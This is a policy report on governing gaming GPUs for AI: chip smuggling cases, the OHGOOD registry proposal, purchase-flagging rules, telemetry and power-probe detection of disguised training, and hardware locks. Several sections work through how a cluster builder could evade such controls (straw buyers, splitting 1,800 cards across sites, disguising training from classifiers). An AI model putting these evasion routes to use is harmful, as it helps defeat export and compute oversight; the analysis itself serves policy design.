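### From mining to AI

Some mining companies later moved into AI. CoreWeave began mining Ethereum with GPUs in 2017 and is now one of the largest companies renting out data-centre GPUs. Hive, a Canadian miner, had about 38,000 Nvidia GPUs when Ethereum mining ended in 2022. Many were workstation and data-centre models, and Hive started renting out some of its GPUs for AI work.

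Others, such as IREN and Core Scientific, had mined Bitcoin on specialised machines that can't run neural networks. These miners were useful to AI companies because of their electricity supply and buildings. The GPUs now in those buildings are mostly new data-centre models.

Most used mining cards had too little memory to be attractive for training, so the mining boom probably contributed little hardware to large-scale AI projects.

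### The GeForce licence

In December 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce driver, the software a computer needs to use a GeForce card, to forbid "datacenter deployment" except for blockchain processing. A company could therefore fill a data centre with GeForce cards to mine Ethereum, but not to train a neural network. Nvidia said at the time that it didn't mean to stop researchers from using the cards on a smaller scale.

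Nvidia's restriction on using gaming cards in data centres is a contract term, and nothing in the card enforces it. The clause didn't define a data centre, so it was unclear whether a university's server room counted. It allows AI work on a home PC, so its main effect is to steer companies towards Nvidia's more expensive products.

Large cloud companies have good reason to comply with Nvidia's driver licence, since they depend on Nvidia for supplies. Smaller rental services such as RunPod and Vast.ai, however, openly list RTX 4090s and 5090s. Many of the gaming cards in the Pluralis-8B training run were probably in rented servers too. People who smuggle cards into China in breach of US export law are also unlikely to follow the licence.

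### Refitted cards

Most retail RTX 4090s are too thick for eight to fit in a standard server, and their fans blow hot air into the case. Soon after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, news outlets reported that Chinese workshops were moving RTX 4090 chips onto new boards with slimmer coolers suited to servers. Versions with 48 gigabytes of memory, double the original, later went on sale in China.

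The extra memory lets each card run and train larger models. If 4 gigabytes go to working data, a 48-gigabyte card can run a model with about 22 billion weights at 16 bits each or 88 billion at 4 bits, compared with 10 billion and 40 billion on an unmodified card. For full training, the limit per card rises from 1.5 billion weights to 3 billion. The chip is no faster, and cards still exchange data over PCIe, but a model of a given size needs half as many cards, so it can often fit in one machine.

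Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a channel that reviews PC hardware, is the most detailed first-hand account of this trade. The team travelled through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews with middlemen, users and repairers. Some repair shops salvaged parts from dead boards and built cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. Gamers Nexus doesn't consider these shops part of the black market as such, because they repair whatever customers bring in, including some export-controlled hardware. Several people the team met used a Chinese saying, "open one eye, close one eye", to describe how others treat the trade.

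Gamers Nexus also investigated the American end of the supply chain. It spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to companies in China, which violates US export law. One of its viewers met a smuggler who drove around several western states with a GPU testing rig in his Prius.

These interviews show that the trade exists and how its parts connect, but not how large it is. Gamers Nexus says the black market is worth billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end AI GPUs in general, with no separate estimate for gaming cards. Refitting also makes individual cards harder to trace, because it separates the chip from any serial number printed on the original board or cooler.

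### Prosecutions

Most US prosecutions over smuggled Nvidia hardware concern data-centre chips.

| Defendants | Hardware | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A co-founder of Supermicro and two others | Servers with Nvidia GPUs | $2.5 billion | Charged in March 2026 |
| The owner of Earthmade Computer | Servers with A100s and H100s | More than $300 million | Charged in September 2026 |
| Hao Global and its owner | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Pleaded guilty in 2025 |
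| Two people linked to ALX Solutions | H100s and, reportedly, RTX 4090s | Tens of millions of dollars | Charged in August 2025 |
| Four men linked to Janford Realtor | A100s and other GPUs | 400 A100s in the first two of four exports | Charged in November 2025 |

The figures are allegations in cases where the defendants have been charged but not convicted. The value in the Supermicro case comes from Kovar (2026), *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*.

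The ALX Solutions case has the clearest link to gaming cards. Press reports on the criminal complaint named the RTX 4090 alongside the H100 but didn't give the RTX 4090's share of the total.

*RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (Connor, 2026) linked those two gaming cards to the alleged Earthmade smuggling scheme, and other hardware sites repeated the claim. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes the goods as high-end servers containing GPUs commonly used for AI. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which draws on the indictment, identifies the chips as the A100 and H100.

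The dates also make it unlikely that RTX 5090s were a large part of the scheme. The Justice Department's account, reprinted in Townhall's *San Gabriel Valley Tech Executive Arrested on Charges of Smuggling $300 Million* (2026), places the shipments in 2023 and 2024, and Nvidia didn't release the RTX 5090 until January 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Chip Nvidia in Cina* reports that the scheme continued until August 2026, which would leave time for some RTX 5090s. An indictment can also mention a card only as an example of what the law covers, so even if the two cards are named, that isn't good evidence that Earthmade smuggled them in quantity.

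Prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, Earthmade's owner, bought servers from US manufacturers using false paperwork that named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had them shipped to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100s, for $7,614,000, or $282,000 each. According to the indictment, a co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each of the two most serious counts, but no court has convicted him.

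If each of those servers held eight H100s, as is usual, the order contained 216 of them. A smuggler would need about 1,000 RTX 5090s to match their peak training speed, which means buying and hiding many more boxes, though a customs officer may find a gaming card less suspicious than an AI server. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that export papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts. That description would be more plausible for gaming cards.

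### Chinese AI companies and the RTX 5090 D V2

Chinese AI companies can also buy gaming cards legally. Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D V2 for China in August 2025, with less memory and bandwidth than the RTX 5090 to comply with US rules. Nvidia aimed it at gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers bought it too, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* describes the card as a workaround for companies that couldn't get data-centre chips and says they could install it in large numbers for training and inference.

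This was the same kind of change of use as mining, because US export rules did not restrict what an ordinary Chinese company did with the card. It still matters for a registry, since a record of the first sale would have shown a gaming card going to a shop.

Chinese customs then reportedly added the RTX 5090 D V2 to a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting Beijing with President Trump. Both articles rely on the Financial Times, which cited a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. The Next Web noted shortly afterwards that the customs administration had published no formal notice and given no legal basis. The most likely reason for the ban is industrial policy, because Beijing had already told its largest AI companies to stop buying other Nvidia chips and use domestic ones.

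Nobody has published a count of the cards that went to AI companies. The Next Web puts the card's sales at a low-single-digit percentage of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, but this seems too high. Even 1% of the $91 billion that Nvidia forecast for the following quarter would be $910 million, or about 400,000 cards at the Chinese launch price of roughly $2,300. If people have bought 7 million RTX 4090s and 5090s in four years, worldwide sales of those cards average only about 440,000 a quarter.

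The Next Web also reports that the ordinary RTX 5090 had reached $5,300 on South Korea's grey market. RTX 5090s lose their cost advantage over H100s priced at $25,000 once they cost about $4,000 each, so a company that could buy H100s at that price would have little reason to pay $5,300 for an RTX 5090. Some of the demand probably came from buyers who couldn't get H100s for $25,000, although gamers and resellers also push prices up when cards are scarce.

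### Identity checks in US shops

In autumn 2026 a customer of Micro Center, an American chain of computer shops, wrote on Reddit that he had to sign a declaration before buying a PC with an RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* describes the form, which asks for:

- the buyer's full name, address, phone number and email
- government-issued photo identification
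- the actual user, if different from the buyer
- the place where the buyer will install the product and its intended use

Under the form, Micro Center will not sell to anyone who intends to let the product leave the United States, "regardless of destination". This is stricter than the law, which would let an owner who moved to Britain take the card along without a licence. Niederste-Berg writes in *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* that the form is meant to keep the cards in the country and make them traceable after an illegal export.

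The evidence is thin, because the news stories trace back to the same Reddit discussion and Micro Center has not explained the policy. The first report came from a shop in Tustin, California. TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* mentions another user who reported the same form in Columbus, Ohio, and others who said a different retailer, Central Computers, already had a similar one. It also repeats a claim that Micro Center has a lifetime limit of one RTX 5090 per customer.

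If that limit exists, it may do more than the declaration to prevent diversion. Someone who wanted 1,000 cards from Micro Center would have to recruit 1,000 customers. Checking identification also makes it harder for a foreign visitor to buy a card on a short trip and sell it at home. But neither measure stops someone from paying local people to buy cards in their own names. Prosecutors have alleged the use of such straw buyers to obtain data-centre GPUs.

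Tom's Hardware points out that the form doesn't include the card's serial number. If police found an RTX 5090 in a Chinese server, they couldn't trace the card to its buyer from the form alone. The shop would have to record the serial number elsewhere, such as on the receipt, and the buyer could still say the card had been resold locally.

### Military and state buyers

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, had obtained American chips from resellers in China, including Nvidia GeForce RTX gaming cards and Intel server processors, despite being on a US export blacklist since 1997. The sales were diversion in the strict sense if the sellers had no licence, even though most Chinese buyers could legally import the same cards at the time.

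The purchases appear to have been small, and a weapons laboratory can use a GPU for ordinary simulations or graphics as well as AI. Other public records mostly concern AI chips. CSET found only 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, and Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military and state bodies had bought small batches of A100s and H100s through little-known suppliers. Because military purchasing is secretive, these records are a poor guide to the total.

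According to Fortune (2025), a 2025 US indictment alleges that China's military sought the Nvidia data-centre GPUs in the case to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Department of Justice says the first two exports contained 400 A100s, sent by Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in any property deals.

The US military, like China's, has shown interest in gaming hardware. In 2010 a US Air Force laboratory built a supercomputer from 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles and 168 GPUs because it cost far less than a conventional machine. The laboratory used it for tasks such as AI research and radar image analysis. Sony and its retailers had sold the consoles as toys and would have recorded them that way in their sales figures.

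### Gaming cards and data-centre chips by volume

Gaming cards almost certainly account for much less of the smuggled computing power than data-centre chips do. Smugglers took an estimated 450,000 or more AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but there is no similar estimate for gaming cards. At 19% of an H100's training speed per card, matching 450,000 H100s would take about 2.4 million RTX 4090s and 5090s, or about a third of the 7 million that people may have bought worldwide.

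If one in twenty of those 7 million cards had gone to Chinese AI users, they would have received 350,000 cards, with the combined speed of about 67,000 H100s. That is 15% of the combined speed of the smuggled data-centre chips, if those were all H100s. By number of cards, the two trades would be nearly the same size. No public evidence shows that the share is as high as one in twenty. Legally sold cards such as the RTX 5090 D V2 would be in addition to these.

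TecnoAndroid reported that an Nvidia spokesperson said less than 0.5% of the company's products had been diverted to China, while officials in several countries suspected that hundreds of thousands of chips were in circulation. Both claims could be true, because Nvidia sells tens of millions of GPUs a year if gaming cards count, and 0.5% of two years' sales could be several hundred thousand chips. But if the spokesperson meant revenue, 0.5% would be about $1.7 billion over Nvidia's two financial years to January 2026, less than the $2.5 billion in servers that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone.

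Court records probably understate the share of gaming cards among diverted GPUs. Investigators have good reason to pursue a $7.6 million shipment of servers before someone buying used RTX 5090s for cash. Server makers also keep purchase orders and packing lists that prosecutors can use, while a person who sells a used card to a stranger may have only the buyer's phone number.

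## When could a chip registry stop tracking a GPU?

Most proposals for a chip registry focus on how to start tracking a chip. *OHGOOD* (Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database), a 2024 proposal for an international register of AI chips and their owners, also covers when to stop. Adam Jones wrote the proposal, according to LessWrong's *Compute Governance* page.

### The OHGOOD proposal

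Under the proposal, a non-profit body would run the register, and a chip would pass through it as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier and sends it to the register with details of the chip.
2. When an owner sells the chip, the buyer confirms the transfer, normally together with the seller, and the register gets the details within about seven days.
3. When a low-risk buyer acquires the chip, the register stops tracking it but keeps a note of the sale, including something like the shop's order number.
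4. Auditors visit large retailers to check that their low-risk sales are genuine.
5. If a high-risk owner later buys the chip from a low-risk one, the high-risk owner has to put it back on the register.

The buyer would have to confirm each transfer, because otherwise a seller could keep the chips and claim to have passed them on. When a company opens an account, the registry would check its identity and require it to name the people who really control it, so that nobody could hide behind a shell company.

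*OHGOOD* proposes three factors for deciding whether a buyer counts as low-risk. The first is the type of chip, since the register would always track chips that cost $40,000 or more or that hardly anyone buys for anything but AI. The second is quantity, because a buyer of thousands of gaming cards might be building a cluster. The third is information about the buyer, such as an unusual payment method, a vague identity, or recent purchases of large amounts of memory, network cards and server motherboards. *OHGOOD* suggests borrowing from banks' anti-money-laundering checks, but it sets no numerical thresholds.

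The order number helps only after a card has been misused. If inspectors find an RTX 5090 in an illegal cluster, they can ask the shop who bought it, provided the shop recorded which card went with which order. Re-registration is the weakest step. *OHGOOD* makes the high-risk buyer responsible for it because a company usually has more resources than a private seller and understands the register better, but a company that is secretly collecting cards has the strongest reason not to report them.

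Starting the registry would be easier than keeping it up to date. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, estimated that registration at manufacture would need only two or three American companies to cooperate, because Nvidia and AMD sold more than 95% of high-end AI chips. But the United States would have to expand its export laws drastically to require reports of sales between two foreign companies, and its allies would probably object.

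*OHGOOD* also suggests permanently disabling features unique to AI training in very high-end chips before untracking them. Regulators would have to weigh the risk that someone uses the chip for dangerous training against the loss of capabilities that other people could have used. The proposal adds that this matters only if AI chips are practical for other work, such as 3D rendering, and says that current ones aren't. That is true of the H100, but the RTX PRO 6000, which came out after the proposal, is practical for such work, though that doesn't settle whether disabling its AI features would be worthwhile.

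### Why gaming cards are hard to track

If people have bought about 7 million RTX 4090s and 5090s in four years, a registry covering them would gain about 1.75 million entries a year. At ten minutes per buyer, registration would take about 290,000 hours a year, which is a nuisance but feasible. The number of owners is a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them, whereas gaming cards belong to millions of people, most of whom own only one.

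Many of these people will sell their card when they upgrade. Suppose owners resell a fifth of the cards each year and report only half of those sales. A tenth of the entries would then become wrong each year, and after four years about a third of the original entries would name someone who no longer had the card.

One of *OHGOOD*'s incentives could help with this. The manufacturer would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of each new chip's price, and the registry would return it in five yearly payments to whoever owned the chip at the time. For an RTX 5090 at its launch price, each payment would be about $20, which would give the buyer of a used card a small reason to register it. Someone assembling an illegal cluster of 1,800 cards would lose about $180,000 in deposits, which is unlikely to deter them.

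Privacy is another difficulty. *OHGOOD* would make the register public by default so that researchers and other governments could check it. Publicly listing companies with large AI clusters may be reasonable, but listing people who keep a $2,000 graphics card at home would also help burglars find targets. The register could hide private owners, but *OHGOOD* favors ending the tracking of small purchases instead, partly to protect privacy.

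A registry must also be able to recognise individual cards. According to *OHGOOD*, a good identifier would be hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. A secret key inside the chip could meet these requirements by producing signatures that nobody else could. A separate security chip costs less than a dollar, but someone could swap it, so the key would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the GPU. Manufacturers can't add such a key to the millions of cards already sold.

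The serial number printed on an ordinary card is easy to lose, for instance when a workshop moves the chip to a new board. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions physical unclonable functions, which derive an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, but says they need more research. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses small differences in how GPUs round numbers as a fingerprint. The fingerprint identifies the model of GPU but not the individual card, so it could show that a server contains RTX 5090s but wouldn't help trace who bought them.

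### A buyer who needs 1,800 cards

Training a model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days takes about 1,800 RTX 5090s at 30% utilisation. A buyer who wants to avoid attention could buy them two at a time, in 900 purchases over a year. The 1,800 cards would be about 0.1% of the 1.75 million high-end cards that people might buy in a year.

To estimate how many honest buyers a rule would flag, one also needs to know how many cards honest buyers purchase. Nobody publishes this, so the following numbers are only an illustration:

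- 1.6 million people buy one card
- 50,000 people buy two
- 4,000 small firms and laboratories buy four each
- 900 studios buy 20 each
- 100 render farms and universities buy 160 each

These add up to 1.75 million cards. Each honest buyer is assumed to place one order and keep all the cards in one place.

| Rule for flagging a buyer | Effect on the 1,800-card buyer | Honest buyers flagged | How the buyer could respond |
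|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more cards in one sale | Catches nothing | 5,000 | No change needed |
| Two or more cards in one sale | Flags all 900 purchases | 55,000 | Make 1,800 single purchases |
| Five or more cards per person in a year | Flags the buyer at the third purchase | 1,000 | Recruit 450 people to buy four each |
| More than 64 cards at one site | Covers the whole cluster, if someone finds it | 100 | Use 29 sites |

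A per-sale rule is simple to apply because the shop needs no information about earlier purchases, but it's the easiest to avoid. Even if the limit were low enough to flag every purchase of two cards, only 1.6% of the flagged purchases would belong to the cluster. Investigators would have to find those among 55,000 honest orders, and the buyer could then switch to buying one card at a time.

The per-person rule flags far fewer honest buyers, but it works only if shops check identification and share their records. A chain that limits its own customers can't see what they bought elsewhere. The buyer could get around the rule by recruiting 450 people at $400 each, which would add $180,000, or 5%, to the launch price of the cards. The risk that one of the 450 talks may deter the buyer more than this cost. Neither kind of rule would cover second-hand cards unless private sellers also checked their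 buyers.

A per-site rule depends on where the cards end up, not how someone bought them, so splitting the purchases makes no difference. But a registry of sales doesn't show where the cards are. That information would have to come from the operator's own declaration, electricity records, an informant or an inspection.

The buyer could also split the cluster across 29 sites with 62 or 63 cards each, all below the limit of 64. Training a model of about 91 billion weights, a typical size for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, takes at least 46 RTX 5090s per copy, so each site could hold a full copy. The sites could then exchange compressed changes about every 20 minutes, as participants in Covenant-72B did. With a limit of 32 cards, no site could hold a full copy, so the buyer would have to run each copy across several sites or train a smaller model. On the assumptions above, the stricter limit would flag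 the same 100 honest buyers, although in reality some studios probably own between 33 and 64 cards.

Audits could also find split purchases, depending on what the auditors check. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to document that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. The 900 purchases would pass this test because the receipts and customers are real. If auditors instead contacted 1% of the people who bought two cards and asked to see the cards, they would expect to reach about nine of the 900, and the chance of missing all of them would be only about 1 in 8,500. They would also bother about 500 honest buyers, some of whom would have sold their cards or given one away. Random checks would be far more efficient than flagging every pair, but few governments would want to inspect gamers' homes.

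### What GPU telemetry can and cannot distinguish

If a registry can't identify risky buyers at the point of sale, it might monitor how the cards are used later through telemetry, the measurements a device reports about itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, cites a classifier that recognised AI training 95% of the time in cooperative data centres, but notes that nobody had systematically tested such a classifier against operators who disguise their work.

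Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran such a test two months later. They used Nvidia's standard monitoring software to read nine measurements once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, memory use, power, temperature, two clock speeds and the PCIe traffic in each direction. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including the RTX 5080 and RTX 5090. There were 867 training runs, about half of them disguised, and 352 inference runs. The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idle GPUs.

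The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of runs as training or not training. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. To test it against unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training data. Accuracy averaged 95.2% for disguises designed without studying the classifier and 92.2% when the average included those that exploited its weaknesses. Against the hardest disguises, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

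These error rates are low enough for a data centre but too high for screening gamers' cards. If a regulator applied them to 7 million gaming cards, of which one in a thousand was training a model, the classifier would correctly flag about 6,900 cards and wrongly flag about 214,000, so only 3% of the flags would be correct. The error rate for gamers could be higher or lower, because the paper's breakdown of non-AI runs doesn't mention games.

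Even the correct alarms would mostly be for harmless activity. The classifier would flag a hobbyist's card fine-tuning a small model as well as a card training in a secret cluster, and a regulator couldn't tell from the nine measurements on one card how many others were working on the same model or who controlled them. The classifier also did poorly on kinds of hardware it hadn't been trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one of the RTX cards, it often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. It did much better on a GPU model that was included in its training data, so a regulator would need sample runs from every model of gaming card it wanted to monitor.

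A card's owner can also tamper with the readings. Monfared and colleagues write that a computer's administrator can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some future hardware will protect the readings from an operator who controls the whole machine.

An outside sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Training stands out mainly because power drops briefly after each batch, during the optimizer update. In this step, the program changes the weights, which mostly involves moving data instead of calculating.

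Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to make training look like inference. The disguise that was hardest to detect updated only a small set of added weights and mixed these updates with a lot of real inference. Their improved detector caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that flagged the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If gaming cards lost as much, the buyer in the example would need between 2,500 and 5,900 cards instead of 1,800. But the experiment used a single H200, and someone has to attach the probe, which is practical in a known data centre but not feasible in a million homes.

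In a third approach, proposed by Monfared and colleagues, a remote computer sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers, which arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else. This requires neither trustworthy counters nor a probe. In one version, the remote computer stores 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and queries it at unpredictable times. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, the answer takes over a third of a second longer. A late answer can show that the GPU is busy or that something has filled its memory, but a demanding game could have the same effect. A gamer would also have to leave most of the card's memory to the remote computer. The paper doesn't give error rates.

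### Four policies for capable gaming cards

The next table compares four ways to treat cards powerful enough to fall within a registry's scope, under the same assumptions as the 1,800-card example.

| Policy | Who has to register | What happens to the 1,800-card buyer | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track every capable card | Every owner, at every sale | Visible unless helpers or unreported resales hide the cards | Privacy, and entries that soon go out of date |
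| Exempt consumer cards | Nobody who owns a gaming card | Invisible to the registry | Depends on other ways to find clusters |
| Track by quantity held | Anyone with more than a set number | Breaks the law by not registering | Needs inspections or informants |
| Release chips as they age | Owners of recent chips only | Visible for the first few years | Someone has to decide when an old chip is safe |

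*OHGOOD* points out that a registry can easily drop a chip that turns out to be harmless, but finding and adding one later is much harder. This gives tracking every card an advantage over the other options, so a government that expects gaming cards to become dangerous might start with broad coverage. But a registry full of wrong entries could be worse than a known gap, because investigators would waste time on people who sold their cards years ago.

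Tracking by quantity puts the duty on the person who assembles the cluster. An owner with one card or four would never have to deal with the registry, while a studio with 160 would file one declaration and update it when the number changed. A dishonest owner wouldn't register, but finding the unregistered cluster would be enough to prove an offence, and the government wouldn't have to show what the owner was training. The limit should count everything one person controls across all sites, because a limit per building would encourage owners to spread their cards across more buildings.

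*OHGOOD* proposes releasing chips from the registry once they are obsolete for leading AI work, which would keep the registry from growing forever. How soon a chip can be safely released depends on which danger the registry is meant to prevent. If the concern is who can build the best models, what matters is a cluster's share of the world's AI capacity. If that capacity keeps growing by 3.3 times a year, the share held by a cluster of 1,800 cards will shrink by a factor of about 36 in three years. But old cards could become more dangerous if better methods reduce the computation needed for a particular dangerous capability. If that computation halved every year, a job that once took 1,800 cards would take 225 cards of the same type after three years.

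A registry could combine these policies by tracking data-centre chips from the factory, exempting small owners of gaming cards, requiring anyone with more than a few dozen cards to declare them, and ceasing to track both kinds of chip after several years.

### Should consumer cards be exempt?

Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer-scale hardware from most controls. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion, provided that governments make reasonable efforts to limit how useful the cards are for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. To limit the cards' usefulness, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on general-purpose features or fast networking, which would encourage makers to sell locked-down products like game consoles.

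Aarne and Petrie expect inspections and intelligence agencies to catch states or large companies that use gaming cards on a large scale. Small groups could still run or fine-tune models on the cards, but they would be unlikely to get a powerful model's weights if the developer protected them. Restricting new cards wouldn't remove the millions already in homes, and recalling them would be impractical. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the administrative costs and harm to trade from restricting gaming cards would outweigh the benefit.

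Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips may remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search. The world's high-end gaming cards have the combined training speed of perhaps 1.3 million H100s, but they are scattered among millions of owners. A government that can't find a million AI chips in data centres would probably gain more from looking for those than from registering gaming cards.

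The argument about protected weights is less convincing, because some developers publish the weights of capable models. An exemption for gaming cards would leave people free to run and adapt those models, but most registries would too, since nobody proposes to track people who own one or two cards.

People planning for a halt to AI development have a stronger objection, because they want to stop much smaller training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set limits on computation. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup>, and would monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup>. The table shows how many RTX 5090s it would take to reach various limits in 100 days at 30% utilisation.

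| Training computation | Status in the proposals | RTX 5090s | Launch price | Power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Monitored in the strictest proposal | 19 | $38,000 | 0.02 MW |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned there as further training | About 180 | $370,000 | 0.2 MW |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned there | 1,800 | $3.7 million | 2.1 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Banned in one proposal, licensed in two others | 18,000 | $37 million | 21 MW |
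| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Banned in those two proposals | 1.8 million | $3.7 billion | 2.1 GW |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, although this rests on a single analysis. Cooling towers reveal the largest sites, but a site of about one megawatt can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of a tenth of a megawatt fits in a 12-metre container. So nobody would notice 19 gaming cards in one place, and satellites would probably miss 1,800, but they might notice 18,000.

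The strictest proposal would also monitor clusters with the speed of 16 H100s. That equals 76 RTX 5090s in peak 16-bit training speed, or 38 in TPP, the measure used in US export rules. A small animation studio could easily own that many. An exemption for consumer cards would therefore make sense under a ban that starts at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but it would make a ban that starts at 10<sup>24</sup> much easier to evade.

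Even so, Rahman and Tajdari, who refer to the same strict proposal, write that such plans generally don't cover consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis and call for further research, but they warn that training methods with low bandwidth needs could shift training runs onto these GPUs.

The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about whether the largest AI developers keep advancing. Aarne and Petrie argue that better methods help large clusters as much as small ones, so the organisations with the most computing power stay ahead and can use their models for defence. Under a halt, the largest developers would stop advancing, while anyone with hidden gaming cards could continue to make progress. Planners would then need either a low limit on how many unregistered cards a person may hold or strong restrictions on research into more efficient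 training.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Some US lawmakers would rather verify where chips are than record who owns them. The usual method is to time a chip's signed reply to a trusted server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, even at the speed of light. A reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip is not in Shenzhen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

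This check suits data-centre chips, which run all day and stay connected. A gaming PC may be off for weeks or have no internet connection, so a missing response would mean very little. The check also needs a protected key in the chip. All 1,800 cards in the example could pass it while sitting in a warehouse in the country of purchase.

The main bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Senate and House of Representatives introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it defines covered products by their export categories, including 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers, and has no performance test of its own. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 seem to be covered because they are in category 3A090, while the RTX 5080 and the slower cards that Nvidia makes for China seem not to be covered.

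The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on covered products before they are exported. An RTX 5090 would need the check before it was shipped to a shop in Germany, but not before it was sold to a gamer in Ohio. The department could also keep a record of where exported products are and who uses them. That record would amount to a registry of cards sold abroad, and the bill as introduced has no rule for when to stop tracking a card after a low-risk sale.

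The bill was still before Congress in late 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They could exclude most gaming cards by limiting the bill to chips designed or marketed for data centres, as BIS did for full export licences in 2023.

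## How have makers locked uses out of GPUs, and did the locks hold?

If a registry stops tracking a card because its AI features have been disabled, it relies on those features staying disabled. GPU makers have disabled features in their own products for years, mostly to protect sales of more expensive models or to comply with export rules. Some of these locks failed within weeks, but one lasted eight years.

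### Six layers

A maker can block a function at any of six layers, and many locks combine several.

| Layer | Who can reverse it | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Anyone willing to break them | Legal risk, and perhaps the loss of a supplier |
| Driver | Anyone with an older or altered driver | One skilled person's work, then almost nothing per card |
| Signed firmware | The maker, or someone who finds a flaw | Possibly years of research, then little per card |
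| Fuses | In principle nobody | Equipment and hours of work on each card, if a flaw exists |
| Board design | A repair workshop | Parts and labour for each card |
| Circuit left out | Nobody | A new chip |

A licence term, such as Nvidia's ban on GeForce cards in data centres, doesn't change the card itself. A driver is a file on the owner's computer, so the owner can refuse an update or install a modified version. Nvidia used its driver to cap how many video streams a gaming card could encode at once, and later raised the cap to five. A commenter in the forum thread *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* wrote that his RTX 3060 could in theory handle ten and that removing the cap was easy.

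Firmware is harder to change because the GPU checks a digital signature before running it. Only the maker has the secret key needed to sign new firmware, so the GPU rejects an altered copy. But signed firmware can still contain a mistake, which affects every card that runs that version.

Fuses are one-time switches that the factory sets and the chip reads each time it starts. Makers use them to turn off faulty parts of a chip, which is one reason an RTX 5090 has only 170 of the 192 multiprocessors in its design. Board design covers everything around the chip, such as the memory and connectors. The Chinese workshops that doubled the RTX 4090's memory changed the board design.

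Leaving out a circuit is the only method that gives an attacker nothing to restore. Nvidia has restricted 64-bit arithmetic both by slowing the circuits that perform it and by including very few of them. It limited those in the GTX 580, the gaming card used to train AlexNet, to a quarter of the speed that the same chip design reached in professional cards. The RTX 5090's chip has very few such circuits. Software can imitate them with ordinary arithmetic, but more slowly.

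### Lite Hash Rate

In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the driver checked for signs of Ethereum's algorithm or similar ones and did not slow the mining of coins that used other algorithms. The card's memory moves 360 gigabytes a second, and each mining guess requires reading 8,192 bytes, so an unrestricted RTX 3060 could make about 44 million guesses a second at its factory settings. The limiter would reduce that to about 22 million.

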